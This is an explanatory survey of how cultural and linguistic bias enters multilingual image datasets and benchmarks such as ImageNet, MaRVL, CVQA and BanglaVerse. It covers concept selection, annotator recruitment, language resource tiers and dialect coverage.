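# Cultural and linguistic bias in multilingual image datasets: choosing concepts, recruiting annotators and covering low-resource languages

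## What an image dataset is made of and where bias enters

An image dataset is a collection of pictures with labels or texts attached. Researchers use these datasets to train AI systems to recognise what a picture shows, and to test how well the systems do it. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers that researchers use to compare systems. The best-known datasets started from English words and hold far more pictures from North America and Europe than from the rest of the world, and systems trained on them tend to do worse on scenes from elsewhere. Adding languages to a dataset addresses part of this problem but can leave the rest unsolved.

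### From a word list to a labelled picture

The makers of a labelled dataset first choose its concepts, the categories of thing or event it will depict, such as "dog" or "bull taming". They search the web for candidate pictures of each concept and then pay people to remove those that do not fit. For a multilingual dataset, speakers of each language also write captions or questions, or translate existing ones.

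ImageNet, the model for later image datasets, took its concepts from WordNet, a lexical database of English begun at Princeton in 1985. WordNet groups words with the same meaning into entries called synsets (short for "synonym sets") and arranges them from general to specific, so that "husky" sits below "working dog", "dog" and "carnivore". Because each entry stands for a meaning rather than a spelling, the word "crane" has two, one for the bird and one for the machine (*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, 2024). In *ImageNet* (2009), Deng, Dong and colleagues set out to illustrate most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets with 500 to 1,000 clean pictures each. Their first release had 3.2 million pictures covering 5,247 synsets. By August 2014, the collection had grown to 14.2 million pictures covering 21,841 synsets (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large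 Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014).

To find candidate images, the ImageNet team sent the synonyms in each synset to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so the team added more queries. For "whippet" they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", taking the extra words from WordNet's definition. They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They collected more than 10,000 candidates per synset on average, but only about one search result in ten at the time showed the right thing.

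Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, did the cleaning. Each worker saw a set of candidate pictures, the definition of the synset and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the pictures that contained the object. Workers were shown only one label, which they could confirm or reject. Several people voted on each picture, and it stayed only if it won what Deng and colleagues call "a convincing majority". Harder concepts needed more votes. Two votes in favour and none against made the team 97% confident that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% that it showed a Burmese cat. Voting continued until the confidence passed a set threshold.

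An independent group later checked a sample and found 99.7% of the pictures correct, but this figure doesn't measure how many correct pictures were left out of the dataset.

### How one word list reached so many systems

From 2010 the ImageNet team ran a yearly contest on a subset of 1,000 synsets with about 1.2 million training pictures, and it became the standard test of object recognition. Other researchers then reused both the list of synsets and the models trained on it. *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures* (Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2021) traces several later English datasets to the same hierarchy, including Visual Genome, a large set of annotated photographs, and NLVR2, which pairs photographs with statements to judge true or false. Cost explains much of this reuse. *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) observes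 that large datasets are expensive to make, so people fall back on free ones, even for purposes their makers never intended.

Newer systems depend less on fixed lists of categories. A vision-language model processes pictures and text together. For example, when shown a photograph of a rangoli, a decorative floor pattern common in India, and asked what this art is called, it should answer "rangoli". CLIP is a type of vision-language model that learns to match pictures with their texts. If a training batch holds four pictures and their four captions, there are sixteen possible pairings, and training raises the similarity scores of the four true pairs and lowers those of the other twelve. The trained model can then compare a picture with any phrase, so nobody has to fix the categories in advance.

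Someone still has to choose the training pictures. For CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million picture-text pairs by searching for texts that contained one of 500,000 queries. They started the query list with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, then added common word pairs, the titles of much-searched Wikipedia articles and every WordNet synset not yet on the list. They also used ImageNet as a main benchmark for the resulting model. WordNet's share is much smaller than in ImageNet, but the search vocabulary was still overwhelmingly English.

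### Three places where bias enters

Liu and colleagues examined how ImageNet and its descendants were built and found three points at which bias can enter: selection of concepts, retrieval of candidate pictures and clean-up.

The first problem with a concept list is what it includes and omits. "Tailgating" is familiar to English speakers but may mean nothing elsewhere. Liu and colleagues matched ImageNet's concepts to Wikipedia pages and counted how many language editions, each with its own selection of articles, had each page. Most of the concepts had a page in 30 editions or fewer, out of more than 300. The count probably exaggerates the problem, since small editions lack pages on many things their readers know well. The evidence for omissions is more reliable. When the same researchers asked native speakers of five languages for common concepts from their own cultures, 21% of the concepts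 they kept were missing from the English WordNet, including Turkish oil wrestling and the South Indian pancake called dosa.

A list can also have the wrong level of detail. Psychologists call the level at which people most readily name a thing the basic level. Most English speakers who see a Blenheim spaniel say "dog" rather than "animal" or "Blenheim spaniel". Liu and colleagues compared 447 ImageNet concepts with the words people had used for the same pictures. The ImageNet labels were deeper in WordNet's hierarchy, with an average depth of 10.6 compared with 8.9 for people's words. The basic level also varies between cultures. Tzeltal Maya speakers, for example, use more specific names for plants than American undergraduates do.

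Dogs are the standard example of this excess of detail. The contest's 1,000 concepts included 120 kinds of dog, according to Russakovsky and colleagues. Liu and colleagues give the number as 147, but that is the figure Deng and colleagues reported in 2009 for the whole of ImageNet. The contest's organisers had swapped in 90 dog categories in 2012 to test whether software could make fine distinctions. That was sensible for a contest, but it became questionable when others adopted the list as a picture of everyday life.

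A dataset can include a concept at a sensible level of specificity and still represent it in a skewed way. Weddings are close to universal, for example, and ImageNet has a synset for "groom, bridegroom". The concept therefore makes the list at the first step, although English words define it and the other concepts on the list determine what a model can confuse it with.

At the second step, the queries were in English and four other languages, none of them Indian. Search results add further distortions, since they do not match real-world proportions of gender or ethnicity and often depend on the searcher's location. Shankar and colleagues identified the country of origin for part of ImageNet and found that about 45% of those pictures came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. These shares describe ImageNet as a whole, but they are based only on the pictures the researchers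 could locate. Still, translating the queries seems to have done little to broaden geographic coverage, since Chinese was one of the query languages and so few of the pictures came from China.

At the third step, suppose a photograph of an Indian groom in embroidered dress and a turban does reach the workers. Someone who pictures a groom in a dark suit might vote no while someone else votes yes, and a picture with split votes is dropped. Liu and colleagues, who had no information on the workers' languages or cultures, raise this only as a possibility. About 49,000 people in 167 countries took part in the labelling, but the total does not show how many came from each country. The size of this third effect is unknown, but the mechanism is real enough, since requiring consensus removes pictures whether workers disagree through carelessness or because they have different ideas of what is typical.

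The effect on trained models is better documented. Shankar and colleagues asked people in Hyderabad to find web pictures of bridegrooms from communities they identified with, then ran the pictures through a model trained on ImageNet. The model was likely to label the grooms "chain mail", a kind of armour, and it labelled other pictures "cloth", "academic gown" or "vestment". A model trained on Open Images, a separate collection, also recognised the Hyderabad grooms much less reliably than the grooms in its standard test set, so the problem was not limited to ImageNet. The experiment does not show how much each of the three steps contributed. It may also understate the problem, because the participants could submit only pictures that a search engine returned.

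Software has since taken over much of the clean-up, but the bias remains. A common method is to use CLIP to score how well each picture matches its text and discard the low-scoring pairs. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* that such filters disproportionately remove culturally specific material, and that the effect remains significant even with 100 billion picture-text pairs.

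### Cultural bias and linguistic bias

The bridegroom case is an example of cultural bias, which concerns what a dataset shows and what it presents as typical. Linguistic bias concerns which languages people can use with a dataset or a system trained on it, and how well it works in each.

Linguistic bias most affects low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few labelled datasets, however many people speak them. Tens of millions of people speak Telugu, for example, yet Wang and colleagues estimate that it makes up less than 0.04% of the web. They class even Hindi as low-resource. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers that mention the term "low-resource", found limited consensus on what qualifies.

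Translating a dataset's questions can reduce its linguistic bias without changing the cultural bias in its images. For *xGQA*, Pfeiffer, Geigle and colleagues (2021) had native speakers translate 12,578 English questions about 398 photographs into seven languages, including Bengali, Korean and Indonesian. Researchers can now test whether a model understands a question in Bengali, but the photographs still come from an English dataset built on Visual Genome, so the Bengali questions are about the same scenes as the English ones.

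*Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (Awal, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) presents CulturalVQA, a dataset of 2,378 questions on pictures from 11 countries. People who know the cultures wrote the questions, such as one asking the name of the pot used for Ethiopian coffee. Annotators could give local terms as answers ("naan" instead of "Indian bread"), but the questions are in English, so someone who speaks only Amharic could not use the dataset.

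The two biases affect each other in practice, because the language of a text is a clue to where its picture was taken. *No Filter* (2024) compared a model trained only on English picture-text pairs with one trained on pairs from around the world. The English-only model was 0.6 percentage points better on ImageNet and 2.2 points worse on Dollar Street, a collection of household objects photographed in homes across many countries. The gaps are small, but a developer who looked only at ImageNet would have picked the English-only data.

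### MaRVL, the running example

Liu and colleagues tried to reduce both biases. Their dataset, MaRVL (Multicultural Reasoning over Vision and Language), covers Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish, and native speakers chose its concepts and photographs. Each example consists of two photographs and a statement that is either true or false of them. In one Tamil example, the statement is that one of the two photographs shows more than two players in yellow shirts taming a bull. It is based on the concept of jallikattu, a bull-taming event at an Indian festival. Annotators wrote each statement to be true of two pairs of photographs and false of two others, so a model cannot succeed by reading the text alone. The dataset's 5,670 examples, built from 1,411 distinct statements and 4,914 photographs, are all for testing.

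The authors acknowledge that they do not natively speak all five languages, and they admit three weaknesses in their method. They found only two to four qualified people per language to write the statements, which may amplify individual biases. They tied the concepts to Wikipedia pages, which may not exist in a low-resource language. They also kept only about five concepts for each semantic field (a subject area such as food or musical instruments), so fields with many everyday concepts got about the same number as fields with few.

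## Choosing which languages and communities to cover

The makers of a multilingual image dataset first have to decide whose concepts and photographs to collect, and whether to group people by language, country or some smaller community. MaRVL is divided by language, so its Swahili part represents Swahili speakers wherever they live. Awal and colleagues grouped by country. Shankar and colleagues used smaller groups, asking people in Hyderabad for pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. Each of these groupings is a proxy for culture, which cannot be counted directly. Manea and Libovický (2025), in *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey*, cite a review of 90 articles on text datasets whose makers had mostly used demographic proxies such as region, language, ethnicity or religion. Others had used subject matter, such as food or values.

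### Pairing countries with languages

*CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) divides its questions by both country and language, into 39 country-language pairs with at least 200 questions each. In total, the dataset has 10,374 multiple-choice questions in 31 languages about 5,239 pictures from 30 countries.

The pairs exist because a language can be spoken in several countries and a country can have several languages. Mexico and Spain share Spanish, but a dish or television star that everyone knows in one country may be unknown in the other, and a single "Spanish" score would average the two. Indonesian and Javanese speakers share a country, so a single "Indonesia" score would hide how much worse a model performs in Javanese. Romero and colleagues report that models did notably worse in Javanese, and in Breton in France, than in English.

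That comparison was possible because annotators wrote every question in both the local language and English. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the best open model tested, answered 60.7% of the Brazilian questions correctly in English and 51.2% in Portuguese. For Mongolia, it scored 40% in English and 27.6% in Mongolian, where guessing would give 25%. The drop within each pair is linguistic, since the pictures and questions stay the same, but language can't explain the 21-point gap between Brazil and Mongolia in English. Unfamiliar content is an obvious possible cause, though the Mongolian questions may also be harder, since different people wrote the two sets.

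The organisers recruited through their own network of language groups and researchers, so the list of pairs depended partly on whom they knew and isn't a planned sample of the world.

### Resource tiers

Once the makers have settled on the unit, they have to choose among some 7,000 languages. The usual measure of how well supplied a language is comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi et al., 2020), which sorts languages into six tiers by the amount of labelled and unlabelled text available. Tier 0, the "Left-Behinds", contains most of the world's languages, which have been neglected in language technology. Tier 2 languages have a small set of labelled datasets. Tier 4 languages have about as much unlabelled text as those in tier 5 but less labelled data. Tier 5, the "Winners", includes English, German, Japanese and Arabic.

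A language's tier averages over very different needs. *Structural Silence* (2026) puts Bengali in the middle of the range. Researchers have worked on translation and sentiment analysis in Bengali, but much less on understanding computer code. The tiers also don't account for pictures, so they are only indirect evidence of how many captioned photographs exist in a language.

### Measuring how different the languages are

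Languages drawn from several tiers can still be closely related. Researchers can check for this using linguistic typology, the comparison of languages by their structure. In *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?*, Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024) examined 110 papers that called their languages typologically diverse and found no agreed definition. Many of the papers gave no justification, and one used English, French and Spanish. Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues proposed two measures of typological diversity, which Manea and Libovický later applied to image benchmarks.

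Mean pairwise syntactic distance is the average distance between all pairs of languages in a sample. The distance for each pair comes from URIEL, a database of sentence structure. Danish and Norwegian are 0.22 apart, Danish and Spanish 0.59, and Danish and Japanese 0.69. *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (2024) points out that samples of different sizes can be compared because the measure is an average.

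Ploeger and colleagues calculate feature inclusion using Grambank, a database of grammatical features. They count a feature as included only if the sample contains every recorded value of it. For definite articles, the sample needs at least one language that has them and one that doesn't. The score is the share of all features that are included.

Average distance and feature inclusion can disagree. A sample of Danish and Japanese has an average distance of 0.69. Norwegian is 0.22 from Danish, and if it is as far from Japanese as Danish is, adding it lowers the average to (0.69 + 0.69 + 0.22)/3, or 0.53, even though the sample still includes both original languages. Feature inclusion cannot fall when a language is added.

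The same thing happens with real datasets. XM3600 contains 3,600 photographs from around the world, with captions by native speakers in 36 languages. The figures below for XM3600 and MaRVL come from Manea and Libovický, except the number of pairs, which is calculated from the formula.

| | MaRVL | XM3600 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 5 | 36 |
| Pairs of languages | 10 | 630 |
| Mean pairwise syntactic distance | 0.691 | 0.629 |
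| Feature inclusion | 56.4% | 91.8% |
| Share of world population (first language) | 13.8% | 49.2% |

Two MaRVL languages are on average about as far apart as Danish and Japanese. Manea and Libovický conclude that XM3600 is much less diverse, but this is true only of the distance between its languages. XM3600 covers far more of the grammatical variation that might cause a model to make errors. Researchers can also correct for its many related languages by averaging results within each related group first, but they can't make up for grammatical features missing from MaRVL by reweighting its languages.

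That correction can lower a model's average score considerably, though it doesn't always. Ploeger and colleagues recalculated published results on XTREME-R, a collection of text benchmarks in which most languages mark grammar mainly with suffixes. On a sentence-matching task, a model called XLM-R averaged 77.3% across languages but 64.9% across types of inflection. On several other tasks the two averages were within about a point of each other, and on a few the corrected average was higher.

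Neither measure captures culture. Manea and Libovický know of no measure of cultural diversity and suggest that linguistic diversity can serve as a proxy "to some extent". The proxy is limited for CVQA, whose makers took most care over distinguishing countries that share a language. Mexico and Spain count as one language in its diversity score, so separating them does not raise the score.

### What existing benchmarks cover

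Manea and Libovický reviewed 23 multilingual benchmarks for vision-language models. Most cover between 4 and 30 languages, and languages in tiers 4 and 5 dominate. For 16 of the 23, the languages covered are the first languages of less than a third of the world's people. (Counting only first languages understates the reach of languages such as Swahili and Indonesian, which most of their speakers learned after another one.)

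MVL-SIB, the benchmark with the widest reach, covers 199 languages, including many from the lower tiers. Together they are the first languages of 70% of people. But it has only 70 pictures, which are the same for every language. About two-thirds of the benchmarks mainly test whether a model understands the same content in different languages, usually using translated text. A handful of others have pictures from many cultures but text only in English. Few benchmarks cover both many languages and many cultures, although interest in culturally specific benchmarks has grown since 2024.

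### How "low-resource" can mislead

Liu and colleagues counted Tamil and Swahili as low-resource languages when they built MaRVL, but they considered only languages with large populations because they needed to find annotators. Tamil and Swahili each have tens of millions of speakers. A result for Tamil shows how well a model handles a widely spoken language with little labelled data, and it may not hold for a language with 50,000 speakers and no Wikipedia edition.

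*Babel-ImageNet* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2023) filtered languages differently. The team used a multilingual dictionary network to find names in other languages for the 1,000 concepts in the ImageNet contest. They found at least ten names in each of 298 languages, most of them low-resource, but evaluated models in only 100. Of these, 92 came from the list of languages used to train an existing text model, and the team picked the other eight because the main machine translation systems did not support them. A language therefore usually needed a fair amount of web text to be tested.

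The team then used the number of names found for each language as a proxy for its resources. A language with fewer than 101 named concepts counted as "very low-resource" and one with more than 667 as "high-resource". The groups are hard to compare because choosing among 80 labels is easier than choosing among 800. This difference favours the lower-resource languages, but most models still did worse on them. One model, mSigLIP, averaged 17% in the very-low group and 57% in the high group.

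Recent datasets face the same constraints. For *MultiInpaintCOCO*, Manea, Libovický and Rösch (2026) started with photographs paired with edited copies that differ in one detail, and had native speakers correct machine-translated captions. The dataset covers 14 languages, spoken natively by 19% of the world's people. Ten are Indo-European, and all except Azerbaijani, which is in tier 1, are in tiers 3 to 5.

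The same study tested how well the tiers predict accuracy. It ranked the languages by several properties and compared each ranking with the accuracy of 12 models. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 no relation. The amount of text in a large web collection had the highest correlation, at 0.56, followed by the number of Wikipedia articles at 0.53. The correlation was 0.37 for the number of native speakers and only 0.34 for the tiers. For example, Japanese, in the top tier, averaged 50% accuracy, while Hindi, in a lower tier, averaged 53%.

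Manea and colleagues suggest that the tiers partly reflect specialised resources, such as collections of parsed sentences, that matter little for training on images. The tiers are also six years old. With only 14 languages, the correlations are rough, and the difference between 0.34 and 0.37 is not meaningful. Still, dataset makers can better predict where models are likely to fail from the amount of web text in a language than from its tier.

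### What the standard variety leaves out

Counting by language also hides differences between dialects. Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens*, tested how dialect affects models' scores in Bengali (Bangla). Their benchmark, BanglaVerse, has 1,152 pictures on subjects such as food, history and sport, with captions and multiple-choice questions that five native speakers wrote in standard Bengali. The team then fine-tuned a language model to rewrite the texts in five regional dialects of Bangladesh. The pictures stayed the same, so any change in a model's score should come from the wording.

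Scores on the questions were slightly but consistently lower in the dialects, by about two percentage points on average across six models. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, fell from 61.2% in standard Bangla to 58.9% in the dialects. Caption scores fell far more, with GPT-4.1-mini dropping from 56 to 41 on a 100-point scale. One model, Qwen3-VL-8B, wrote captions about equally well in both, but it scored only 41 even in standard Bangla.

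Two other AI models graded the captions from 0 to 1. The last column of the table shows how often the rewriting model got words wrong when the team compared its output with genuine dialect sentences.

| Variety | Caption score (Gemini as judge) | Caption score (GPT-5-mini as judge) | Word error rate of the rewriting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bangla | 0.504 | 0.505 | n/a |
| Rangpur | 0.460 | 0.450 | 42% |
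| Noakhali | 0.437 | 0.418 | 59% |
| Barishal | 0.435 | 0.432 | 48% |
| Sylhet | 0.433 | 0.407 | 62% |
| Chittagong | 0.426 | 0.416 | 68% |

Rangpur did best with both judges, and Sylhet and Chittagong did worst. Sayeedi and colleagues attribute the high error rates for Sylhet and Chittagong to their distance from standard Bangla, and note that linguists often classify them as separate languages. If so, even researchers who count a dataset's coverage by language have to decide whether Bangladesh's majority speaks one language or several.

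Part of the loss in caption scores in the table may come from faulty dialect text, because the dialects with the lowest scores are also the ones that the rewriting model reproduced least accurately. Native speakers judged 92.6% of the sampled texts flawless across all nine varieties, but they checked only 90 per variety. The caption task also required models to write in dialect, which is harder than understanding it. The two-point loss on the questions is probably the better estimate of how much understanding suffers, and the caption results mainly show how well a model can reply in a person's own variety.

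BanglaVerse uses the same pictures for every dialect, so it measures only linguistic bias. Its results cannot show whether people in Sylhet would have chosen different festivals or dishes.

### Whether a country can stand for a culture

The same concern, applied to countries, is the basis of a broader objection. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, reviewed 20 text benchmarks and criticised six for treating nations as cultures. Drawing on anthropology, they argue that states are political constructions, shaped by colonisation and migration. A national label hides differences of ethnicity, language and religion inside the border and ignores communities that live across it. Some labels are coarser still. One benchmark pools Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and another treats Arabic as standing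 for "Middle Eastern culture". (A related complaint, that a few annotators cannot speak for a whole group, is a matter of recruitment.)

Still, showing that a dataset neglects a group requires some unit to count. Shankar and colleagues, for example, counted ImageNet's pictures by country to show how far it leans towards the United States. AlKhamissi and colleagues concede that the nation can remain useful as "one layer among many", alongside local and transnational ties.

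The reply shows that a dataset needs units, but not that the units must be countries. The Hyderabad experiment used communities and still found a measurable gap. CVQA's pairs separate Javanese from Indonesian, and BanglaVerse finds differences within a single country. The objection is therefore right, at least about language. There is less evidence on cultural differences within countries, because few datasets record anything below the national level.

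Finer units require more questions, though. With 200 questions and a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. Dividing those questions equally among four communities leaves 50 for each and raises the margin to about 14 points, which would exceed most of the differences a researcher hopes to find. Keeping the original precision would take 200 questions for each community, and people from each to write them.

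Dropping countries would also lose information. CVQA has an India-Bengali pair, while BanglaVerse draws largely on Bangladesh, with subjects such as the Padma Bridge and the national parliament. A dataset that recorded only the language would merge the Indian and Bangladeshi material. An easier approach is to record country, language and, where contributors are willing, region or community for each item, and to report scores only for groups large enough to support them. Small communities would then have no score of their own, but later contributors could add items for them without rebuilding the dataset.

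## Choosing the concepts

After choosing languages and communities, dataset makers need a list of concepts to depict. They can reuse an existing list, ask native speakers for one, choose concepts for fixed categories or have a language model write the list. Many recent projects combine these methods. Concepts left out at this stage are hard to add later, because nobody looks for pictures of them.

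### Inheriting a list

Reusing an existing list of concepts takes almost no work, but the list's faults carry over. One such fault is excessive detail. Liu and colleagues found that ImageNet's labels were on average 1.7 levels deeper in WordNet than people's own words. The difference is smaller than the spread within either group (the standard deviations are about 2.5 and 2.0 levels), so many of ImageNet's labels are no more specific than everyday words. ImageNet's makers deliberately preferred specific synsets because they wanted a "densely populated semantic hierarchy".

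For English speakers this is mainly a technical fault. A model spends much of its training learning to tell dog breeds apart, and later datasets repeat the pattern. When Liu and colleagues grouped 1,000 pictures from NLVR2 by visual similarity, many of the clusters were different kinds of dog. The software that measured similarity had been trained on ImageNet, which probably sharpened those clusters. A developer could fix this by moving every label up a level or two, so that "Blenheim spaniel" becomes "dog".

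That fix fails once the dataset serves more than one culture. ImageNet has a label for the koto, a Japanese string instrument. English speakers who saw pictures of one called it an "instrument", while Liu and colleagues expect that Japanese speakers would say "koto". This is an anecdote, and they did not test Japanese speakers, but the reasoning holds for any object that is ordinary in one place and exotic in another. Changing the label to "instrument" would suit the English speakers but lose the word Japanese speakers would use. No single level of detail suits both groups, so choosing one means treating one group's vocabulary as the default.

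Switching to a WordNet in another language doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues decided against it because many of those databases are translations of the English one, so they lack the concepts that English lacks. They don't mark the basic level either.

Some recent projects take their concepts from Wikidata instead, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) describes CulturalGround, a set of 22 million questions on 42 countries. Its makers collected Wikidata entries by region and used properties such as place of birth and occupation as signs of cultural relevance. Only people have a place of birth, and individual people are by far the largest type of entry, with 109,000 items, followed by administrative districts and infrastructure, according to *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language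 Models* (2026). A model can memorise a politician's face, but it can't generalise from it as it can from a type of drum. The 2026 team had to discard whole groups of entries to find visual categories. It also used the CROPE dataset, which builds partly on MaRVL, so researchers are now reusing MaRVL's concepts too.

### Asking native speakers

Native speakers supplied MaRVL's list of concepts through a method close to free listing, in which people write down whatever comes to mind for a given category. Liu and colleagues chose this method because people tend to name the most familiar members of a category first.

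The headings came from the Intercontinental Dictionary Series, a database that collects vocabulary from languages all over the world in 22 chapters. Liu and colleagues kept the parts that concern concrete objects and events and arrived at 18 semantic fields:

- birds, mammals, flowers, fruit, vegetables and agriculture
- food, drinks, clothing, utensils and tools, and the interior and exterior of the house
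- sport, celebrations, education, musical instruments, visual arts and religion

Five speakers of each language then named 5 to 10 concepts per field. They gave a link to each concept's Wikipedia page, or just its name in the rare cases where they found no page. The researchers counted one vote for every speaker who named a concept. They dropped concepts with a single vote and kept the five with the most votes in each field, or more if there was a tie.

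An invented example shows how the rule works. Suppose five speakers each name five drinks, making 25 entries.

| Drink | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | 5 | Kept |
| Coffee | 4 | Kept |
| Yoghurt drink | 3 | Kept |
| Plum juice | 2 | Kept (tied for fourth) |
| Millet beer | 2 | Kept (tied for fourth) |
| Mineral water | 2 | Kept (tied for fourth) |
| Seven other drinks | 1 each | Dropped |

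The tie leaves the field with six concepts. The seven dropped drinks might include one speaker's odd favourite, but also something everyone in one region drinks daily. Voting doesn't distinguish between them, and how often it excludes a genuine concept depends on the number of speakers.

The real vote produced 86 to 96 concepts per language. The counts in the third column are calculated from the percentages that Liu and colleagues report.

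| Language | Concepts kept | Missing from English WordNet | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 96 | 18 | 18.8% |
| Swahili | 88 | 7 | 8.0% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 94 | 26 | 27.7% |
| Turkish | 90 | 19 | 21.1% |
| Tamil | 86 | 26 | 30.2% |
| All five | 454 | 96 | 21.1% |

The last column is the best evidence in favor of asking people for concepts. WordNet has no entry for more than a quarter of the Tamil and Chinese concepts, so a team that started from it would have missed them, however carefully it translated the rest.

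The low figure for Swahili doesn't mean Swahili speakers live more like English speakers. Their concepts include the avocado and the flute. English has ordinary words for both, but a photograph of either may still look different from the American pictures a model was trained on. Because each concept needed a Wikipedia page, the speakers may also have chosen things that people elsewhere write about.

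Of the concepts kept, 72.4% had at least three votes, which Liu and colleagues read as high consensus. The percentage is that high partly because the rule had already removed every concept with only one vote. The other 27.6% had two votes, so most of the panel had not suggested them. A second round in which the speakers judged each other's suggestions would have shown whether the rest of the panel rejected these concepts or just hadn't thought of them.

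Speakers earned £0.10 for each link they listed, up to ten links per field, so listing cost at most £90 per language before platform fees. The captions cost £0.60 each, or about £850 for the finished set. A team that already has to recruit native speakers to write its texts therefore has little financial reason to skip the listing step.

### What the researchers had already decided

In MaRVL, the researchers chose 18 fields and the speakers chose concepts within them. The fields are called "universal", but choosing them took some interpretation. The dictionary's chapter on motion became "sport", the one on time became "celebrations", and the one on cognition became "education". These are reasonable ways to turn abstract headings into things that can be photographed, but another team might have turned motion into transport. Six of the fields concern animals, plants and farming, and none concerns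 vehicles, shops or paid work. A minibus taxi, an everyday sight in many East African cities, has no obvious place in the list. Speakers could have caught gaps like this if the researchers had first asked them what the fields should be.

The instructions also shaped the answers. Liu and colleagues asked for concepts "commonly seen or representative in the speaking population of the language", and repeated that these should be common or popular, to keep out unusual items of heritage and folklore. But asking about fields such as religion and celebrations encourages traditional answers, and the final list includes oil wrestling and jallikattu. Perhaps the speakers didn't follow the instruction, or these events seem ordinary to people who grew up with them. An outsider who removed them as folklore would have been imposing their own view of the culture.

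The limit of about five concepts per field probably does more damage. Suppose the same five speakers each name ten dishes, and two dishes get five votes, three get four, four get three, three get two, and ten get one. The rule keeps the first five dishes and drops four that most of the panel named, yet among drinks it kept mineral water with two votes. A concept in a field with many familiar concepts therefore has to be better known to be included. The limit also gives a community with many everyday dishes and few sports a list with the same proportions as that of a community with few dishes and many sports.

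The limit keeps the five languages comparable and the number of pictures manageable, but a team could get most of that benefit by setting the same vote threshold for every field and letting the number of concepts vary. It would then have to report results per field as well as overall, so that a language with many dishes isn't judged mainly on food.

*Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2025) still uses a cap of this kind, allowing up to five items per category for each of 57 countries in three categories (cuisine, traditional attire and musical instruments). It has 243 items, an average of 1.4 per combination of country and category. Most combinations are well below the limit, so raising it would add few items without a better way of finding them.

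### Filling fixed categories

Other makers skip the concept list and give contributors a set of categories to fill. This is quick to organise and lets people choose subjects that no list would have suggested. Romero and colleagues did this for CVQA, whose contributors picked pictures and wrote questions under ten headings:

- vehicles and transportation
- cooking and food
- people and everyday life
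- sports and recreation
- plants and animals
- objects, materials and clothing
- brands and products
- geography, buildings and landmarks
- tradition, art and history
- public figures and pop culture

The first seven of CVQA's ten categories come from OK-VQA, an English-language dataset of questions that require outside knowledge. Romero and colleagues created two more by splitting OK-VQA's category for geography, history, language and culture, then added pop culture. In *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn*, Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) criticise this borrowing because OK-VQA's makers never meant to study culture. Across 35 papers, they found that category lists varied between datasets and had little theoretical grounding. CulturalVQA, for example, has five categories.

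The objection is fair, but the borrowed categories include vehicles and brands, which MaRVL did not get from its more scholarly source. A general-purpose list can cover ordinary life better than one designed to capture culture.

CVQA's lack of balance between categories is a more practical problem. Romero and colleagues set no quota per category, reasoning that cultural knowledge varies between places. This respects local differences and avoids the fault of MaRVL's cap, but it makes scores harder to compare between countries. Suppose a model answers 70% of food questions and 50% of landmark questions correctly, whichever country they come from. It would score 65% on a country with 150 food questions and 50 landmark questions, and 55% on a country with the reverse. The ten-point gap would come entirely from the mix of questions. Researchers can remove it by averaging the category scores, provided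 each category has enough questions to give a stable score.

Categories also leave out concepts that are hard to photograph or name. *Confused Tourists* uses its three categories because a single, clear object usually represents each item, and excludes festivals and games as too ambiguous. *NormViz* (2026) finds that image benchmarks have likewise mostly tested recognition of things like food, clothing and landmarks. Benchmarks seldom include social norms because these are harder to isolate and label in web data.

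A dataset limited to objects such as dishes and costumes can make models look better than they are. *CultureVidBench* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested video-generation systems on 828 cultural elements from 12 countries, in 14 categories. It broke rituals into steps, so that a Chinese wedding tea ceremony became kneeling before the parents, serving tea and receiving red envelopes. The systems were generally better at objects than at social practices and rituals. Generating a scene is a different task from recognising one, but the result suggests that a test made up of dishes and costumes covers the easier part of a culture. The elements were taken from Wikipedia and the reference site Cultural Atlas, so the study does not show whether residents would have chosen the same ones.

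A survey gives some idea of which concepts residents would pick. *Cultural Authenticity* (van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) analysed open-ended answers from people in nine countries about the artifacts, practices and other attributes they considered most important in their own culture. A language model sorted the answers into 11 categories. On average, 45% of the labels were for buildings and places, 14% for customs, 7% for food and 1.5% for clothing. The share for food ranged from 1.4% in India to 14.3% in France.

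Dataset makers shouldn't copy these proportions, because the question's mention of artifacts may have made people think of monuments, and what people consider important is not always what they see every day. Still, the differences between countries are large enough that equal quotas would suit few of them. Clothing is probably prominent in cultural datasets more because it is easy to photograph than because it matters to the people who wear it.

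### Asking a language model

A language model can fill such categories in minutes, for any number of countries. For *CultureVLM*, which covers 188 countries, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract concepts in 15 categories from Wikipedia articles. They kept concepts that appeared at least twice in the articles on a country, then used GPT-4o to remove any that were too general. This left 19,682 concepts, or about 105 per country, slightly more than MaRVL has per language.

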